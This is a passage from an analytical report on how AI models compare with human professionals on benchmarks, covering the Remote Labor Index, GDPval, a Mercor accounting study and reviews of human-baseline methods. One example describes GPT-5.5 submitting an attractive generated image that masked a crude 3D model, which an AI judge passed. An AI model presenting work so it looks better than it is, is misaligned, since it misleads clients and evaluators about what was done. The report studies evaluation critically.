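| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 |
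| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

The first five results come from the leaderboard in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, and the last four from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. With 240 projects, the sampling error on 41.3% is about 6 points either way, so the jump from Fable 5.1 to Fable 5.2 is too large to be due to chance.

Part of the earlier rise from 2.5% to 15.8% came from giving the agents more resources, so it doesn't measure improvement in the models alone. At the start, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had up to 24 hours, over 30 professional programs and $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also criticised each draft as a demanding client would. This is a fair way to find out what a system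 can do.

Scores also depend on who judges the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it until it matched human verdicts on older models. The judge then passed GPT-5.5 on 17.9% of projects and Opus 4.8 on 18.8%, two to three times the rates given by human evaluators. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a bathroom, but the 3D model it was supposed to be based on was crude and misshapen. An evaluator has to open the 3D file to notice. Anthropic does not state in its table who judged its four results. The official scores come from human evaluators, and if Anthropic's do too, the best system now matches the professional on about two projects in five.

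The professional's own score on this test is 100% by definition, so a useful human baseline would have to come from other freelancers given the same briefs. Some of them would surely fail, since the originals are samples of past work that freelancers offered and the researchers then filtered for quality. Without such a baseline, it is hard to say how far 41.3% is from a typical freelancer's score.

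### One model, two very different scores

In October 2025, GPT-5 had a win rate of 39.0% on GDPval and an automation rate of 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Both tests compared GPT-5 with experienced professionals, so the 37-point gap needs explaining.

The kind of work is probably the main reason. Mazeika and colleagues argue that earlier tests, including GDPval, concentrate on writing, web research and office tasks, which models do relatively well, while the freelance market includes much more design, video and 3D work. Their results fit this explanation. The few successes were mostly in sound editing, image generation, report writing and charts made with code. Agents did badly at architecture and games, where they have to operate a program and look at the result to check their work.

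Length is a less convincing explanation. The freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index took people about four times as long on average as the GDPval tasks, and GDPval win rates fell as tasks got longer. But models passed long Remote Labor Index projects at least as often as short ones. A model that can write code in minutes that would take a person hours may still be unable to transcribe a song that a musician can transcribe quickly.

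The standards also differ. A GDPval product only has to be better than the other one to win, whereas a freelance project has to be acceptable to a client. The evaluators of the freelance projects also know which product is the professional's, which may make them stricter with the model's. These differences could plausibly lower a model's score somewhat, but they don't explain failures such as corrupted files and videos that are too short.

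Scores also depend on which kinds of work a test covers. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) think it is a mistake to select tasks by their share of the economy, because they expect AI to earn most of its early revenue in a few fields. Their test covers chip design, cybersecurity, quantitative trading and similar work, and leaves out government, real estate and insurance. The best model scored 12%, which shows that the test is hard for models, but showing that professionals do better would require their scores on the same test.

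### Twelve accountants

One company, Mercor, did give people the same tasks. Mercor recruits professionals and sells data and tests for AI development, and it hired 12 licensed accountants to do simplified versions of four tasks from its accounting benchmark. Barton (2026), in *Human Baselines for Benchmarks*, calls them junior, although they had about five and a half years' experience on average. Each task was a month-end close, in which an accountant searches a company's files for the right figures, does the calculations and fills in a table of results.

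The accountants averaged about 37% without AI. Claude Opus 5 scored 100% on all 20 of its attempts and finished each in under ten minutes, while most of the human attempts took between half an hour and three hours. The model cost $0.21 per correct item, and the accountants cost $10.35. Mercor had planned to measure how much AI helps accountants, but people can't improve on a model that already scores 100%.

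Twelve people are a small sample, but even the best of them scored below the model, so a larger sample would be unlikely to reverse the result. The four tasks are a more serious limitation, because their writers originally designed them to make models fail, with realistic requirements that are easy to overlook and that affect everything after them. The writers expected a junior accountant to score 30% and a mid-level one 55%.

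Such a design lowers scores because one mistake makes every later figure wrong. Suppose a table has ten figures, each calculated from the one before, and an accountant gets each step right 80% of the time. The average score would be 36%, compared with 80% if the steps were independent. A score of 37% is therefore compatible with doing most of the individual steps correctly. In an office, a colleague might catch the first mistake before it affected later figures.

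Mercor has a commercial interest in the result, because a striking comparison helps advertise its benchmarks. The study would be more persuasive if someone independent repeated it. Barton is open about most of the weaknesses and warns that the tasks tested what models do best, such as following detailed instructions, and left out client communication. The superhuman claim looks sound for this narrow kind of task, compared with accountants working alone with no knowledge of the company, but it doesn't extend to accountants in general or to accounting as a whole.

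The lead is also recent. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the accountants' average on the same tasks.

### One ability or several

If tests of paid work measured something quite different from examinations, some models would do well on one and badly on the other. Zhu looked for this pattern in scores from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. The main analysis used 96 model configurations (models at particular reasoning settings) with scores on all 12 benchmarks. Four benchmarks represented paid work, including GDPval and a test of banking tasks. The other eight tested academic knowledge, scientific coding and similar skills.

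Zhu first used factor analysis to look for a small number of hidden abilities that could explain why scores rise and fall together. In the analysis with three factors, one factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks share. It was closely related to release date, as one would expect if newer models are better at nearly everything. Even after Zhu adjusted for release date, the four work benchmarks did not form a separate factor under the rule set in advance.

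The other test was to hide one work benchmark and predict its scores from the remaining eleven. A simple average of the others explained 77% of the variation in the hidden scores. Three factors explained 81%, a small but statistically reliable improvement. But the improvement was at least as large for the academic benchmarks, so it doesn't show that paid work requires a separate ability. The improvement also reversed with a different family of prediction methods.

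A company choosing between models can therefore use a general ranking as a good first guide to their ranking on GDPval. The similarity between the rankings doesn't show that a model that outscores experts on an examination also outperforms them at work, because two tests can rank models in the same order even if the best model is far above people on one and far below them on the other. Zhu's analysis contains no human scores and no data on how models performed in an actual workplace.

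### From tasks to a job

Mollick (2026) points out in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that in most jobs, using a computer is only one task among many. This limits how much even a model with a perfect score can raise output. An accountant who works 40 hours a week might spend 15 of them on the kind of work in Mercor's study. If a model more than ten times faster at that work did all of it perfectly, the other 25 hours would remain, and the accountant could do 1.6 times as much. If checking the model's work took 5 hours, the figure would be 1.33.

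Epoch AI, the research group that reran GPQA, tested models on its own staff's work. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, on which Epoch held six models to the standards it sets for its employees. The models had to gather context and use tools, much of which GDPval's detailed requests make unnecessary. The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the requirements, as Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report. A later round included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, and again no model met the employee standard, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

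A system that meets 65% of the requirements may finish fewer than 65% of the tasks. An article with a clear structure, good prose and one invented statistic may meet most of the requirements, but an editor can't publish it. Mazeika and colleagues abandoned detailed marking schemes after finding that a design could satisfy the listed points and still look unprofessional. Eleven tasks from one research organisation are a narrow sample, but they resemble a job more than self-contained requests do.

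Barton notes, as do Hong and colleagues, that benchmark scores have risen much faster than AI's measurable effect on the economy. Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, that developers sometimes train models for the tests, and that test designers usually aim to distinguish new models from old ones rather than from people. Slow adoption by companies could also produce this gap, so the gap doesn't prove that the scores are misleading.

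A better product also may not lead to a better result, as in the Kenyan clinics mentioned earlier. For example, a client may accept a floor plan and discover only during construction that a wall is in the wrong place.

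## How human baselines are made across the field

The faults in the human scores on SuperGLUE and MMLU could be peculiar to a few famous tests. In *Human Baselines in Model Evaluations Need Rigor and Transparency*, Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025) reviewed 115 human baselines to find out how common such faults are. The baselines all came from evaluations of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind systems such as ChatGPT.

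The team looked at how psychologists, economists and political scientists measure differences between groups of people. From this they drew up recommendations for designing, running and reporting a human baseline, condensed them into a checklist and applied it to the 115 studies. They concluded that most comparisons between people and AI aren't very trustworthy. Many studies tested too few people, and others in effect gave people and AI different tasks, as when a person sees a shrunken photograph and a model sees the full one. A missing checklist item may only mean that researchers didn't report something they did, but readers can't judge how careful a study was if it doesn't describe its methods.

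Funke, Borowski and colleagues (2020) proposed an earlier checklist of this kind for vision in *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines*. The reporting standard *STREAM (ChemBio)* also covers tests with no human baseline, for which developers should explain why a baseline would be inappropriate or impractical and offer some other comparison.

### One group of people, several human scores

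Researchers also have to combine many people's answers into one score. The survey *Recent Advances in Natural Language Inference* (2019) lists three common methods: averaging people's scores, taking a majority vote, and measuring how often annotators agree. Some benchmarks also had an "expert" score, typically from the researchers who built the dataset.

Two newer benchmarks base their human scores on the stronger attempts. *TasteVal* (2026), a test of skill at planning experiments, recruited 24 people with directly relevant research experience. It paid them to study the field for 4 to 16 hours, then gave them fixed time and computing budgets. At least two people attempted each task, and the best attempt became the human score. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (2025) recruited 517 people online to explore small simulated worlds and collected 20 attempts at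 each problem. Its human score for each problem is the 80th percentile of those attempts, because low scores often reflected a lack of effort.

To see how much the rule matters, suppose everyone in a group answers 60% of yes/no questions correctly, all the questions are equally hard, and people make mistakes independently.

| Rule | Human score |
|---|---|
| Average person | 60% |
| Majority vote of five people | 68% |
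| Better of two attempts at each question | 84% |
| 80th percentile of 20 attempts at each question | almost 100% |

On a question with only right and wrong answers, the 80th percentile is "right" whenever at least five of the 20 people are right. Nobody in this group is right more than 60% of the time, so the last figure is higher than any actual person's score. The effect would be smaller if the same people did best on every question. SQuAD's rule made the human score too low, but rules like these can make it too high. A model that falls short of an inflated human score may still be better than nearly everyone who took the test.

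### 445 papers on language model benchmarks

Most benchmarks for language models have no human score. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) narrowed 46,114 papers from six leading conferences to 445 that introduced a benchmark. Twenty-nine experts answered a set of questions about each paper, recording a human baseline in 146 cases (32.4%) and none in 305. (These add up to 451, presumably because a few papers had more than one entry.) The share was nearly half among the image-question benchmarks that Kang and colleagues audited.

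Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the rest have to work out for themselves whether a one-point lead could be due to chance. Most papers (78.2%) defined the ability they were meant to test, but about half of the definitions concerned contested ideas such as "harmlessness".

Two reviewers independently coded a sample of 46 papers. They agreed 80% of the time on whether a paper had a human baseline, so the share with one may be off by several percentage points. They agreed only 54% of the time on whether a paper defined the ability being tested, close to the 50% expected from coin tosses, so the 78.2% figure is weak evidence. The review also leaves out tests that companies publish without going through a conference.

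Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations: define the ability, test only that ability, choose representative items, acknowledge the limits of reused data, prepare for contamination, use statistics, analyse errors and justify the test's validity. None of them includes collecting a human baseline, so a benchmark could meet them all and still not support a claim of superhuman performance.

Freiesleben and Zezulka (2026) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology* that a score by itself supports at most a conclusion about how a model would do on more items of the same kind. Even that requires enough test items, drawn at random from the same source and independent of the model. Any wider conclusion needs further assumptions. They recommend stating the conclusion, listing its assumptions, gathering evidence for and against each, and narrowing the conclusion to what the evidence supports. This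 would make claims of superhuman performance easier to judge. For such claims, the assumptions have to hold for the human score as well as the model's. For example, a reading test can't show what well-motivated adults can do in general if its human score came from workers in a hurry.

### New answers to old questions

Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *On Benchmarking Human-Like Intelligence in Machines*, tested whether people agree with the gold labels of existing benchmarks. They took 30 items from each of nine tests of social and commonsense reasoning and collected about ten answers per item from 117 people recruited online. Participants rated every option on a slider from 0 to 100, rather than picking one, and separately rated their confidence.

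| Test | Answers that agreed with the gold label |
|---|---|
| Simple ethical questions | 88% |
| Irony | 73% |
| Dark humour | 73% |
| Reasoning about fantasy worlds | 73% |
| Whether an action is morally permissible | 72% |
| Everyday social situations | 68% |
| Whether a remark is supportive | 45% |
| Average of all nine tests | 69.7% |

The two tests missing from the table are about what other people believe or intend. The overall average implies that agreement on them was also about 68%.

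On the test of supportive remarks, people agreed with the labels less often than random guessing would have, though this could be bad luck in the choice of the 30 items. The remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art" is labeled "unsupportive", but participants rated its supportiveness 69 out of 100 on average. A model that matched 90% of this test's labels would be 45 points ahead of people, but that lead would show only that the model had learned what the test's makers meant by "supportive".

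Participants were often confident in ratings near the middle of the scale, so uncertainty doesn't fully explain their disagreement with the labels. Many seem to have found a remark somewhat supportive, which a yes/no label can't express.

Ying and colleagues chose these tests because they cover matters of judgment, so the results don't show that 30% of gold labels are wrong across the field. They also distinguish "human-level" systems, which are as accurate as people, from "human-like" ones, which give similar answers and make similar mistakes. Their recommendations, such as comparing a model with the full spread of people's answers, are for tests of human likeness and not for systems such as theorem provers, which don't need to reproduce people's errors.

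### Separating ability from other causes of a high score

A model may score well because it has the ability being tested, because it is large, or because something about the test suits it. Kearns, who co-wrote the 445-paper review, tries to separate these causes statistically in a master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2025). The thesis uses the scores of 4,395 openly available models on 19 tasks, including detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them.

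Kearns first adjusts each score for guessing. If s is the score and c is the score that guessing would give, the adjusted score is, apart from a choice of scale,

ln((s − c) / (1 − s)).

A score of 75% on a task with two options and a score of 60% on a task with five both become zero, since both fit a model that knows half the answers and guesses the rest. The adjusted score on task i is then

Σₖ Lᵢₖ aₖ + eᵢ, where aₖ = wₖ ln n + rₖ.

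Here aₖ is the model's level of ability k, n is its number of parameters, and Lᵢₖ is how strongly task i depends on that ability. The effect of size on the ability is wₖ, and rₖ is the part of the ability that size doesn't explain. The last term, eᵢ, covers whatever is peculiar to task i, such as confusing instructions. The method finds the abilities, without naming them, from how scores rise and fall together. Kearns then interprets each ability by looking at which tasks depend on it.

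Without the adjustment or the size term, one ability accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks share. Kearns considers that ability largely a stand-in for size. With both changes, the two largest abilities accounted for 41% and 36%. With the adjustment alone, they accounted for 41% and 37%, so the adjustment's new scale for the scores, rather than the size term, seems to have broken up the dominant ability. The size term did improve the balance between the model's fit and its complexity.

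Kearns also left out each task in turn and predicted its scores from the other tasks. The new method had a lower error than an established one on 12 of the 19 tasks. If the two methods were equally good, the new one would do at least that well about 18% of the time. Its average error was about a fifth lower, but about 70% of that reduction came from a single task, and the difference in average error was not statistically significant.

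The method is a promising way to check whether several tests measure the same thing, but it can't yet establish that a score reflects ability. If a developer had trained a model on all 19 tasks, the model's scores would rise together, and researchers using the method would count the rise as ability.

### Whether a test measures the same thing in people

All the test takers in Kearns's data were models. A comparison with people raises a further problem, which Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, describe using the idea of measurement invariance. A test has this property if people and models with the same underlying ability would get the same spread of scores. In a simple case,

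score = α + λ × ability + noise,

and both α and λ have to be the same for the two groups.

Suppose λ is 10 for both groups, but α is 20 for people and 50 for models, because models have seen many similar questions. A model with an ability of 3 would score 80, higher than the 70 scored by a person with a greater ability of 5.

Psychologists check for such differences before comparing groups of people. Sühr and colleagues want AI researchers to do the same or develop tests specifically for AI. They compare giving a model a human intelligence test to putting a heart rate monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may display a number even though the robot has no pulse.

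This is a serious objection to claims that a model is more intelligent than people or better at understanding other minds. It is a much weaker objection to a claim about a particular job. If a system finds more cancers than radiologists do on a representative set of scans, with the same false alarm rate, a hospital can use that result without knowing whether the system and the radiologists share an underlying ability.

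### The cost of asking people

Researchers often leave out a human baseline because of the expense. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), which tests AI agents on finding and organising information, has no controlled human baseline. It estimates that each of its 110 tasks would take a person about three hours, and that paying one person per task at $15 an hour would cost $4,950 in total. Professionals' work on GDPval tasks cost an average of $361 per task, and at that rate 110 tasks would cost nearly $40,000. Money may also not be enough, because very few people in the world could answer some of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam.

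But not every comparison needs a precise baseline. If people are right about 80% of the time, testing them on 25 items gives a margin of error of 16 percentage points, 100 items give 8 points and 400 items give 4. Differences between people would add to these margins. At $45 an item, those baselines would cost $1,125, $4,500 and $18,000. The smallest could show that a nearly perfect system is ahead of people, but even the largest couldn't settle a claim based on a half-point difference. A developer who can't afford a baseline can still publish the benchmark without claiming that any system has outperformed people on it.

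Careful baselines are also feasible on a fairly large scale. *GAIN* (2026), which tests decisions about when to depart from a rule, had seven crowdworkers judge each of 1,200 scenarios. It gave them the same instructions as the models and included dummy scenarios to catch people who weren't paying attention.

Sharing the work would lower the cost for everyone. *CogGym* (2026) converts experiments from over 30 laboratories into a common format, so researchers can give the same experiment to models and to new participants online. *CogGym* measures how closely models match people's behaviour, but the same approach could work for ordinary benchmarks, which measure how often models are right.

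Using AI models in place of human participants has been proposed as a cheaper option. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, would allow this only for early screening, because the models probably understate people's biases, fatigue and variety. Their caution seems right, since when Kang and colleagues asked models to predict people's answers about pictures, the predictions barely changed with how long people had viewed the pictures.

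### People, teams or task requirements

Kulveit and colleagues also have a more basic objection to human baselines, which is that comparing AI alone with a person alone encourages developers to build replacements for workers. They argue that researchers should put more effort into measuring what people and AI achieve together. A system that asks good questions or admits uncertainty may be more useful to work with than one with a higher score.

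They would keep tests of AI alone, which they consider fast and cheap, and reserve trials with real teams mainly for systems close to deployment. Measuring teams still requires a human baseline. To know whether a doctor and a model do better together, researchers also have to measure each alone.

Other researchers measure AI against the demands of the task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) uses 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning and knowledge of natural science. As *Scales++* (2025) describes the method, an AI model rates each test item from 0 to 5 on each scale. A system's results on the rated items then give a profile of its abilities, which researchers can use to predict whether it will succeed on a new task. The predictions depend on how good the ratings are but require no human test takers.

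For safety, it is often better to compare a system with the requirements of the job than with people. If a factory needs a gauge reader that is right 99.9% of the time, a system that is right 97% of the time is unsuitable even if the average employee manages only 95%. But many jobs, such as literary translation and diagnosing rare diseases, have no agreed minimum accuracy. For these jobs, the practical question is whether a system would do better than the people who do the work now. We can't tell this from a rating of task difficulty unless people have been tested on the same scale.

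*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* proposes reporting, for each of ten broad abilities, the percentage of people in a sample that a system outperforms. This avoids treating "human level" as a single number, but claims about the very best people would still need large samples. If a system outscored all 100 people in a random sample, up to about 3% of the population could still be as good or better. With a sample of 12, the size of Mercor's group of accountants, that figure rises to 22%.
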